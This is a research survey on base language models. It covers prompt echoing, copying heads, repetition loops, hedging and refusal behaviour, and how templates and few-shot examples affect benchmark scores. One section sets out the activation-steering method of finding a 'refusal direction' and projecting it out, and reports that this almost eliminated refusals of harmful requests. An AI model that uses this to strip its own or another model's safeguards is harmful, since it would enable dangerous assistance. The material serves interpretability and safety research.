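In the first experiment, every model received every prompt in sets A and B, including those written by other models. The researchers sampled 20 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 and one at each lower temperature. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were full or partial echoes, meaning they began with at least 40% of the prompt.

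| Model | A, T = 1 | A, T = 0.3 | A, T = 0 | B, T = 1 | B, T = 0.3 | B, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.13 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.03 | 2.08 | 2.34 | 8.95 | 9.38 | 9.11 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.63 | 4.69 | 5.73 | 2.27 | 10.16 | 12.50 |

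Most models rarely echoed their prompts, even when the prompts were collected to provoke echoes. The highest rate was 15.36%, for a compressed version of SmolLM2 on set B at temperature 0. Compression did not increase echoing in every model. The lower-temperature figures are rough, because each percentage is based on 384 outputs and one echo adds 0.26 points.

In most cases, echoes were more common at a lower temperature, so random sampling alone does not explain them. Temperature also affected how complete the echoes were. On set B, Gemma produced no full echoes at temperature 1, but 8.95% of its outputs were partial echoes. At temperature 0, 8.33% were full echoes and 0.78% were partial.

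Sampling can break off a copy partway through because the small chance of leaving it at each token adds up. If each token has a 95% chance of being copied, sampling will copy the first 40 tokens of a 100-token prompt about 13% of the time, but the whole prompt only about 0.6% of the time. Greedy decoding will copy the whole prompt every time.

In the second experiment, the researchers searched the public instruction-tuning data of the OLMo and SmolLM models for echoed prompts. They counted a match if the first five words of the prompt appeared together anywhere in that data. For OLMo, they found matches for 32.63% of the prompts that produced echoes and 9.38% of those that did not, compared with 26.33% and 17.97% for SmolLM. Matching five words is a very weak test of memorization because common openings will match by chance. Most echoed prompts had no match, and the search did not cover pretraining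 data.

The third experiment tested whether a model would continue a copy of the prompt that the researchers had started. They used set C and forced each output to begin with the first 2, 3 or 5 tokens of the prompt, then let the model continue with random sampling. The table gives the percentage of outputs that became full or partial echoes.

| Model | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
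| Gemma 3n E4B | 16.1 | 31.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.7 | 24.3 | 39.8 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11.7 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 10.6 | 20.2 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.7 |

Gemma's 16.1% is its rate with two forced tokens. Its natural rate on these prompts was probably close to zero, because the researchers had chosen prompts that did not produce echoes. Part of the increase from two to five forced tokens comes from the measure itself, since the forced tokens presumably count towards the 40% needed for a partial echo. The shortest prompts had about 24 tokens, so five forced tokens took the model about halfway to that threshold. But even with five, most outputs stopped copying before they reached 40%, so a short copied opening makes an echo more likely but does not guarantee one.

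The fourth experiment gives the best evidence about the mechanism. Okulska and colleagues ranked each model's attention heads with the repeated-random-sequence test and disabled the 8 or 16 that scored highest. For comparison, they disabled 16 heads chosen at random. They then repeated the temperature-1 test on sets A and B together. These are the percentages of outputs that were echoes:

| Model | All heads active | Top 8 off | Top 16 off | Random 16 off |
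|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.65 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.97 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Disabling the copying heads almost eliminated echoes in every model. In Gemma, echoes fell from 764 to none, while disabling random heads left 715. But in Llama, disabling random heads also cut the echo rate by more than half, so some of the drop there may come from general damage. The published results don't show whether the models could still write sensible answers without their copying heads, which matters because a model that can't write coherent text won't echo much either.

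### From tuned models to base models

All six models were instruction-tuned, but it is reasonable to infer that these results also apply to base models, because induction heads form during pretraining and base models copied strongly in the self-reinforcement experiments.

Later training also seems to leave other kinds of attention head largely unchanged. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) measured how strongly each head finds information in long texts, both in base models and in versions with further training, including chat tuning. The correlation between a base model's heads and those of its further-trained versions was above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between models from different families.

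However, a head can be present in a base model but affect its output differently than it does after tuning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied heads that make a model follow cues in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user. The base model Llama-3.1-8B already contained these heads, but they had a much larger effect in chat format after the researchers trained the model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. Instruction tuning might similarly change when copying heads take effect, so the tuned models' echo rates can't be used to estimate how often their base versions echo.

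Tuning does not remove the tendency to follow patterns in the text. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 tuned models to give one fixed answer to every question, such as "USA". They then inserted earlier replies in which the assistant had answered "EU". After three such replies, only six of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half the time, averaged over five similar pairs of answers. Llama 3.3 70B almost always followed it, even after 50 such replies. Copying earlier replies differs from echoing the user's prompt, but the results show that tuning can suppress copying much better in some models than in others.

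Nobody has yet explained what starts an echo. The forcing experiment supplied the first tokens, so it could only show how an echo continues. Disabling the heads could have stopped echoes from starting, continuing or both. An induction head works by matching the current token to an earlier occurrence of it. After "What is the capital of France?", the current token is the question mark, which has no earlier occurrence to match.

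A template might provide the missing match. If line breaks come before and after the question, the head could match the two line breaks and promote "What", the first word of the question. Chat templates might have the same effect by placing similar markers before the user's message and the model's reply. This is a conjecture, and it would not explain why only some prompts in the same template produce echoes.

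The content of a prompt seems to matter too. Most of the models echoed the prompts in set B more often than those in set A, and the set B prompts often contained no request for the model to answer. Okulska and colleagues leave the question of how an echo starts for future work.

### Repetition when knowledge runs out

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) describes repetition as a fallback behavior that models produce when they don't know enough to continue correctly. The paper studied models repeating their own output and did not measure echoes of the prompt.

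Their main test used 95 questions with short lists of correct answers. A typical prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by a new line with the number 1. There are only five such colors, and no question had more than 15 correct answers, so a model that filled all 25 places had to invent or repeat some. The researchers classed the first appearance of each answer as correct or false and any later appearance as a repeat.

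The Pythia models suit this comparison because they are base models of eight sizes trained on the same data. With greedy decoding, the smaller ones mostly repeated answers they had already given. The larger ones gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. Early training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B also mostly repeated themselves, while later checkpoints repeated less and made up more.

The researchers also asked about invented people, for whom no correct answers existed. False answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while repetition fell.

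When Ivgi and colleagues no longer specified 25 answers in the prompt, larger Pythia models still repeated fewer answers per list than smaller ones (9.7 compared with 16.4) and gave more false ones (6.2 compared with 2.9). The requested number was therefore not the only cause of the difference. A similar shift appeared in biographies of obscure people.

Instruction-tuned models generally repeated less and invented more than their base versions. Llama 3 70B was an exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject after tuning, and so gave fewer answers of every kind. The content of the tuning data also matters. When Li and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition, its rep-2 score fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. When they instead used more repetitive instruction data made from Wikipedia articles, the score rose to 54.1%.

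Ivgi and colleagues tested the effect of sampling temperature on Pythia-12B, with five outputs per question. Higher temperatures reduced repetition, but the model gave more false answers and fewer correct ones. Anyone who raises the temperature to reduce loops should therefore check whether the new text is true. They did not test penalizing repeated tokens, another common remedy for loops.

Within a single list, models usually gave correct answers first, then false ones, then repeats. This order was far too consistent to be chance. Ivgi and colleagues see it as a sign that models fall back on simpler behavior as their uncertainty grows. But as a list gets longer, models also have more earlier answers to copy, so the order alone doesn't show whether they are running out of knowledge or becoming more inclined to copy.

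### Uncertainty and the copying heads

Strong copying heads and missing knowledge can together make a model repeat an earlier answer. Suppose that at some point in a list, copying an earlier answer has a probability of 0.3. If the model has learned the correct next answer, that answer might have a probability of 0.5, and greedy decoding will pick it. If it hasn't, the same 0.5 might be divided among ten candidates at 0.05 each. Greedy decoding then copies the earlier answer, although the probability of copying is still 0.3.

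Sampling at temperature 1 would pick one of the ten guesses half the time. This matches the result for Pythia-12B, which gave fewer repeated answers and more false ones at higher temperatures. Once a model has copied something, it is more likely to copy again, an effect called self-reinforcement.

Results from reasoning models also suggest that difficulty makes loops more likely. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several on competition mathematics. All looped at low temperatures, smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems.

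Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found evidence that repetition has more than one cause, so the two explanations need not conflict. They gave the base model Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they built a second prompt that contained the looping text twice, so that the model only had to keep copying. They could then compare the same repeated text after two different prompts.

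After the ordinary prompts, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the first cycle. After the prompts that already contained the repeats, the probability started low and rose quickly. The researchers had chosen the ordinary prompts because greedy decoding from them led to a loop, so the looping tokens were bound to be the most probable ones. The difference between the two kinds of prompt is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that loops in ordinary text come from uncertainty.

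A high probability also doesn't prove that the model had the relevant knowledge because, as Ivgi and colleagues point out, falling back on repetition itself raises the probability of a repeated token. Their experiments created uncertainty through the choice of questions and did not measure it inside the model.

Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each attention head favored the next token of the loop over the most likely alternative. Two heads favored it after both kinds of prompt. After ordinary prompts, their contribution jumped at the second cycle, when the text contained enough repetition to copy. Many other heads had favored the loop from the start. They suggest that something else starts the loop and that the copying heads contribute once there is a repeated sequence to match. Mahaut and Franzon's evidence is correlational because they didn't disable any heads.

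The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of repetition. One depends on a specialized copying circuit that develops late in training. The other appears very early and occurs when attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. If this is right, disabling induction heads would not stop every loop.

The training-data and attention-head explanations are also compatible, since training produces the heads. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites work in which the amount of word-pair repetition in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. It also notes that researchers have to train their own models to test cause and effect, so these experiments cover only a few models trained in one way.

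The role of uncertainty in echoes of the prompt is much less clear. In the Turking Test, GPT-2 copied its input more often on the tasks where its accuracy was lower, which fits the uncertainty explanation. But there were only four such tasks, and their wording differed. A better test would use a single template to give a base model questions it can and can't answer, and count the echoes with its copying heads on and off. If uncertainty starts echoes and the heads continue them, echoes should be more common on the questions the model can't answer and nearly disappear when the heads are off.

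## Why base models hedge, and when they do not

A base model that lacks an answer may repeat itself, invent an answer, or write "I don't know". Four things make such a hedge more likely. People hedge in the text that models learn from. A prompt may cast the speaker as an assistant, who sometimes has to decline. The prompt may contain an example of someone declining, which the model copies. Chatbot transcripts, which include many stock refusals, may also have ended up in the pretraining data. Much of the evidence concerns harmful requests, where the usual output is a refusal such as "I cannot help with that", so it applies only partly to factual questions.

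### Uncertainty in human answers

People who answer questions online hedge more than people who ask them. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted phrases in the Pile, an open pretraining dataset, using the part that comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These are the counts per million words:

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |
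| Certain, such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" | 280 | 104 |

A model that has learned these proportions should hedge more often in an answer than in a question. But the uncertain phrases in the table usually lead into an answer, so they better explain why a model says "Maybe it's Paris" than why it says "I don't know".

Many of these phrases do not express real doubt either. In a sample of posts the researchers read, people often wrote "I think" to soften an instruction or a correction, as in "I think you meant to write". People asking questions wrote "I'm sure it's a simple error" while admitting they were stuck. A model could learn both habits as style, with no connection to what it knows.

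### Kissane and colleagues' experiment

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. They gave three base models and their chat versions 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark, using greedy decoding. They counted an output as a refusal if it started with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

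On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers expected the phrase list to miss some of the base models' refusals, and they also read outputs as a check.

None of the base models received a request on its own. Each prompt marked a turn for an assistant:

| Base model | Chat version | Prompt given to the base model |
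|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | The chat version's own template |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B IT | The chat template, with colons added and the role "model" renamed "assistant" |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.1 | "USER:" before the request and "ASSISTANT:" after it |

The researchers changed Gemma's template because the base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense under the original one. This small change turned many echoes into outputs they could score. The 48% rate applies to dialogues with an assistant, and it might have been very different for bare requests.

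Kissane and colleagues then used activation steering to find out whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. The method has four steps:

1. Run a model on 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and average its activations for each group.
2. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a vector called the refusal direction, r.
3. To cause refusals, add a multiple of r to the activations at one layer.
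4. To prevent refusals, remove the part of every activation h that points along r, at every layer: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

Adding the direction made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests, and they also began to refuse harmless ones. The direction worked whether it came from the base model or its chat version. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. Kissane and colleagues concluded that for these two models, chat tuning mostly strengthens a mechanism that pretraining already produced.

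Later results make that conclusion look too strong. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of 100 harmful requests, while the final tuned version refused 98%. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusal rate to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from the tuned model only cut the rate to 95%. The two directions were also very different.

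Du and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models the original claim is based on. A direction from a tuned model can make its base version refuse, but a direction from the base model has much less effect on the tuned one. Pretraining therefore seems to supply part of the mechanism, which tuning can build on.

### Leaked transcripts and incompetent refusals

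Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted many of its replies online. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 trained their models after that date, so the models could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals, and many of the refusals they produced read like a chatbot's.

LLaMA 1 7B's web data all dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. ChatGPT transcripts can't have caused those refusals.

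However, LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, its chat version, were long and moralistic. When Kissane and colleagues steered LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction, it often gave what they call an incompetent refusal, claiming that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, as in "I don't know how to do that."

Removing the refusal direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing harmful requests. In Vicuna, removing its own refusal direction worked, but removing LLaMA 1's did not. Leaked transcripts may therefore have changed both how later base models refuse and what happens inside them when they do. But only one of the three models predates ChatGPT. Kissane and colleagues note that it was also less capable, and it sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering.

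The later models' training data may also have differed in other ways. Commenters on the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and one suggested that this explains more of the refusals than leaked transcripts do. Filtering out harmful replies to harmful requests could make refusals a larger share of the replies that remain. Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text generated by Qwen 1.5 models, though nobody in the discussion knew whether Qwen 1.5 had similar data. Developers can also deliberately add refusals to pretraining text, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes.

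Llama 3.1 8B was also released well after ChatGPT, yet its refusal rate of 21% is lower than LLaMA 1's, which was about half. The two experiments used different requests, so the figures don't show which model refuses more readily. Still, they make it unlikely that exposure to chatbot text is enough to produce a high refusal rate.

Ordinary human writing is the most plausible source of LLaMA 1's refusals. In the comments, one of the researchers guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. This would explain the incompetent refusals well, but the guess came from a Twitter discussion, not a count of such sentences.

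### The assistant in the prompt

One commenter doubted that the three models were base models and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. Another participant then tried Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile. That dataset dates from 2020, so it contains no ChatGPT transcripts.

Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests when only the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" surrounded each one. The participant then put Vicuna's system prompt in front, an opening text that describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. With this prompt, Pythia refused 100% of the harmful requests, often incompetently.

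A promise of helpful answers led to more refusals. A base model predicts what the described speaker would write, and a polite assistant is likely to decline a harmful request. One commenter said the model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous. A prompt that introduces an expert might also affect hedging, since experts sometimes decline questions outside their field, but these experiments tested only assistants.

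The Pythia result comes from an informal check, reported in a comment with little detail. Under the plain template, the model often wrote nonsense. There is no figure for harmless requests under the system prompt, so Pythia may have refused those as well. Even so, its refusal rate on the same kind of request rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt changed, so it is hard to treat either figure as the model's natural refusal rate.

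Another commenter could not find anything in the Pile like one of Pythia's refusals. This is weak evidence that the refusal did not come from human text, since a model can combine familiar phrases into a sentence nobody has written before.

### Examples of declining

A few-shot prompt can also make a model hedge. Suppose the prompt shows four questions about capital cities with their answers, a fifth answered "I don't know", and then a new question about France. At the final "A:", the model's induction heads promote the words that followed "A:" earlier. These include "Rome" and "Madrid", which are poor answers to the new question, and "I don't know", which can follow any question. If two of the examples end with "I don't know", it is also the only repeated answer.

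TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, has a standard prompt that includes an example of declining to answer. A base model that declines to answer with this prompt may be copying the example, whether or not it knows the answer.

Ivgi and colleagues tested whether examples of stopping could prevent false answers. They placed three solved list questions before the real one. Each example gave the correct answers and moved on to a new list when they ran out.

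Pythia and OLMo stopped only slightly more often than before and still gave more than seven false answers per list on average. Llama 2, and especially Llama 3, often followed the examples and changed the subject, but the share of false answers still grew with model size. The experiment does not explain why the families differed. It also tested whether models would stop, not whether they would say "I don't know", and an example with those words might have worked better or worse.

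Instruction-tuned models instead received a direct instruction to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of them gave more false answers with this instruction than without it.

### Lists and dialogues

The Pythia models never abstained when Ivgi and colleagues had them continue lists about invented people. One prompt began "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura:", although no manga artist of that name is known. Models of every size invented or repeated titles. The models also seldom stopped or changed the subject when prompts about real subjects left out the request for 25 items.

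The format can explain why this differs from the refusals from Pythia 12B. "I don't know" is an ordinary reply in a dialogue, but hardly anyone writes it in a numbered list of manga, where a title normally follows each number.

Whether a base model hedges can depend more on the format of the text than on the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model knows nothing about the artist and divides 60% of the probability equally among 20 made-up titles, so each gets 3%. In a dialogue, "I don't know" might have a probability of 10%, which makes it more likely than any single title. After the number in a list, it might have a probability of 0.01%, which makes it less likely than any of the made-up titles, even though the model is equally uncertain about the titles in both cases.

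The two experiments also differed in content: one asked for harmful help and the other for obscure facts. A request for instructions on a crime may lead to a refusal in any format. Neither group tried the question about Haru Tanemura as a dialogue, which would have shown whether format or content made the difference. Format is still the better explanation for the complete absence of abstentions, because the same family of models readily produced statements of inability elsewhere.

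### Do hedges track what a model knows?

A model's hedges are informative if it hedges more on questions it would get wrong. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*. They counted words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in the responses of Llama 2 base models and their tuned chat versions. The prompts did not ask the models to express uncertainty.

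They used AUROC to measure how well these counts separated two groups of responses. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen response from one group contains more hedge words than a randomly chosen response from the other, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first row of the table compares responses to unanswerable and answerable questions, and the other rows compare wrong and right answers.

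| Comparison | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable or answerable (SelfAware) | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Wrong or right (TriviaQA, trivia) | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Wrong or right (SciQA, science) | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Wrong or right (CoQA, questions about a passage) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Wrong or right (StrategyQA, yes/no reasoning) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Wrong or right (GSM8K, school maths) | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The base models' hedging helped somewhat to identify unanswerable questions, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?", but barely helped to identify wrong answers. People write cautiously about unanswerable questions, and a model can imitate that style without checking its own knowledge. But an ordinary trivia question looks much the same whether or not the model can answer it correctly.

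The measure also tends to give longer responses higher scores, because Tomani and colleagues counted hedge words without dividing by the length of the response. A base model that keeps writing after its answer may therefore score higher because of hedge words in unrelated text.

The models' probabilities were more informative than their words. Tomani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the probability was spread across the groups. This measure scored 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.89 on CoQA for the base models, but was near chance on the reasoning and maths questions. A base model can spread its probability across several answers and still state one of them without hedging.

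Du and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B base model whether a statement was true. On six sets of statements, the classifiers were right 77% to 97% of the time. They also worked about as well on the tuned model's activations as classifiers trained on that model. The base model therefore carries usable information about truth, at least for simple statements, but that information need not affect whether it writes "I think".

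### Recent comparisons of base and tuned models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities (the nth root of the product of n probabilities) was at least 0.95. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, give confident errors as a share of all wrong answers.

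| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of errors, base | Share of errors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 1.0% | 16.5% |

Part of the difference may come from longer answers. If a tuned model writes a 15-token sentence in which 14 tokens are certain and the key word has a probability of 0.5, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.5^(1/15), or about 0.955. The sentence counts as confident even though the model was unsure of the answer. The researchers gave three tuned models the same bare prompts as their base versions, which should have reduced this problem, but the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

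Huang and colleagues measured probabilities, so they found that base models are less sure of their errors, not that they hedge more in words.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) studied wording, but only in tuned models. Five recent models answered 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in a version that left out who or what it was about. The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The AUROC was 0.56, close to the scores for Llama 2. Hedging was still a weak sign of error, so tuning does not seem to have fixed this. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

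*AbstentionBench* compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a series of models tuned from it, on questions that a model should not answer directly. Training on example responses and then on human preferences generally made the models abstain more often. The main exception was questions about a passage that lacked a necessary detail, where the tuned models abstained less often than the base model, with a sharp drop after the first stage of tuning. A final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers also reduced abstention.

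The scoring leaves some doubt about whether the exception shows that base models are better at noticing missing information. If a base model continues the passage and never answers, the judge model could mistake that for an abstention. The researchers found the judge 88% accurate against human labels, but they checked it only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

None of these three studies tests whether verbal hedges in recent base models reflect what the models know. The closest results are for Llama 2, which was released in 2023.

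A hedge can also change the answer that follows it. *Navigating the Grey Area* tested this by making GPT-3, a base model, continue from phrases such as "I'm certain it's". Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 answered 47% correctly after uncertain phrases and 40% after confident ones. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Discarding the hedged answers as less reliable would therefore have lowered overall accuracy. The researchers chose the phrases, so the result doesn't show when GPT-3 would hedge by itself.

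### How far hedging is a default

Kissane and colleagues write that base models refuse a significant amount "by default". This is fair if it means that the models refused without being separately tuned or prompted to, but it does not mean that they usually refuse harmful requests. In the experiment by Tomani and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave safe responses to only 7.4% and 9.0% of two sets of harmful prompts, judged by keywords. Those prompts were designed to get past safeguards, which may explain some of the gap from 48%.

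There is less evidence that base models hedge on ordinary requests. Kissane and colleagues found that base models refused only 3% of harmless requests, and Du and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 1%. Both groups looked for refusal phrases at the start of the output, so they could have missed some versions of "I don't know", and the true rate of hedging may be higher. Still, these figures give no reason to expect a base model to decline most everyday requests, even when the prompt casts it as an assistant.

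The case that base models hedge by default is weakest on factual questions. The Pythia models never abstained on lists about people who did not exist, even though "I don't know" would have been the best answer. If a base model hedges on half the questions in a factual test, the first things to check are whether the prompt introduces an assistant and whether it includes examples of declining to answer.

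## Prompts and scoring methods that get an answer

An evaluator whose base model echoes, continues or hedges can change the prompt, the scoring method, the way the program picks tokens, or the model itself. It makes sense to try them in that order, because a new prompt takes minutes and leaves the model untouched, while training produces a different model. Each remedy also changes what the test measures. On a test with free-form answers, the score is a product of three shares:

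score = (share of outputs that attempt the question) × (share of attempts that are right) × (share of right attempts that the scoring program recognizes)

If a model attempts 40% of the questions, gets 75% of those right, and the scoring program marks 90% of those right answers as correct, the score is 27%, though only the 75% has much to do with the model's knowledge.

### Templates

The smallest change is to turn the question into an unfinished statement, such as "The capital of France is". *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) uses this approach for multiple-choice questions. It gives base models a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question, both preceded by the same short introduction. A base model is unlikely to continue an unfinished statement by repeating the question or with "I don't know", since few writers break off mid-sentence to admit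 ignorance. The method therefore suits tests of knowledge, but it would hide hedging in a test meant to measure it. A request such as "Write a poem about Paris" also can't be naturally rephrased as an unfinished statement.

The best comparison of templates comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They wanted to train base models by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding outputs that contain the correct answer. A model that never answers never earns a reward, so they first needed templates that made the models answer. They gave 500 maths questions to six base models: Qwen2.5-7B, two Qwen2.5-Math models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. They compared three templates:

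- No template: the question alone.
- The R1 template: a description of a user and an assistant who reasons before answering, then "User:", the question, "Assistant:" and a tag that opens the reasoning.
- The Qwen-Math template: the Qwen family's chat markers, with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output tried to answer the question, however badly, or only continued the text. The three Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time without a template, probably because their pretraining already included questions paired with answers. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than with none. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, so size alone does not make a base model answer.

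Liu and colleagues then scored the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five maths benchmarks, using greedy decoding. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The published table also lists a score of 0.2% on the AIME 2024 benchmark for the 7B model without a template, but the average of 38.2% is only correct if that score was about 20%.

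The 7B model solved 69% of the problems on another of the five benchmarks, MATH500, when it saw the bare question, but anyone who tested it only with the R1 template would conclude that it cannot do maths. A wrong template can hide a model's ability in two ways. The prompt may look so unlike the text the model learned from that the model writes something other than a solution, which lowers the first factor in the score. Or the model may solve the problem but put the result where the scoring program does not check, which lowers the third. The score falls to zero either way, and the evaluator can find out why only by reading the raw outputs.

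Further training gave more evidence that the model already had the ability. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning under each template. The starting scores differed widely, but all three versions reached about 40% when trained on a suitable set of questions. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on grade-school problems alone nearly doubled the score on the much harder tests. Grade-school problems can hardly have taught the model competition maths, so the training probably restored an ability that the template had hidden.

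A Llama model shows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues trained a 3B version further on text that joined maths questions to their answers, and its average score fell from 6.0% to 0.14%. After reinforcement learning, it scored 20.7% and the version they started from scored 14.8%, so the scores before reinforcement learning would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Trying several templates and keeping the one with the highest score may favour memorized answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.5% on one set of maths problems without a template and 48.8% with one. Given only the first 40% of each problem, it still gave the right answer 31.0% of the time without a template and 10.4% with one. A model that can answer a problem after reading less than half of it has most likely seen that problem in training, so some of the higher score without a template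 may come from memorized text.

A safer way to choose is to compare answering rates, as Liu and colleagues did. The evaluator can do this on spare questions, before seeing scores on the real test. The answering rate doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so choosing by it is less likely to reward memorization.

A test of refusals or hedging needs more care, because a template that introduces a speaker also affects what that speaker is likely to say. A description of a polite assistant, for example, made Pythia 12B refuse every harmful request. For such tests, it is better to start with plain labels and report results for at least two templates.

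### Few-shot prompts

If no template works well enough, the next step is to add solved examples. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the examples and the template's wording each contribute, using five maths benchmarks and one of logical reasoning. One template contained a statement that the model was an expert, an instruction to reason step by step, and a format for the answer. The other just placed "Problem:" before the question and "Solution:" after it. The table gives the average scores in percent for each template with and without solved examples.

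| Base model | Instruction | Instruction and examples | Labels | Labels and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

Every model got its best average score from prompts with labels and examples. With the instruction alone, the 70B Llama model scored far below the 7B Qwen model, but with labels and examples the gap shrank to about six points. A ranking based on the instruction prompt would mostly have shown which models respond to instructions.

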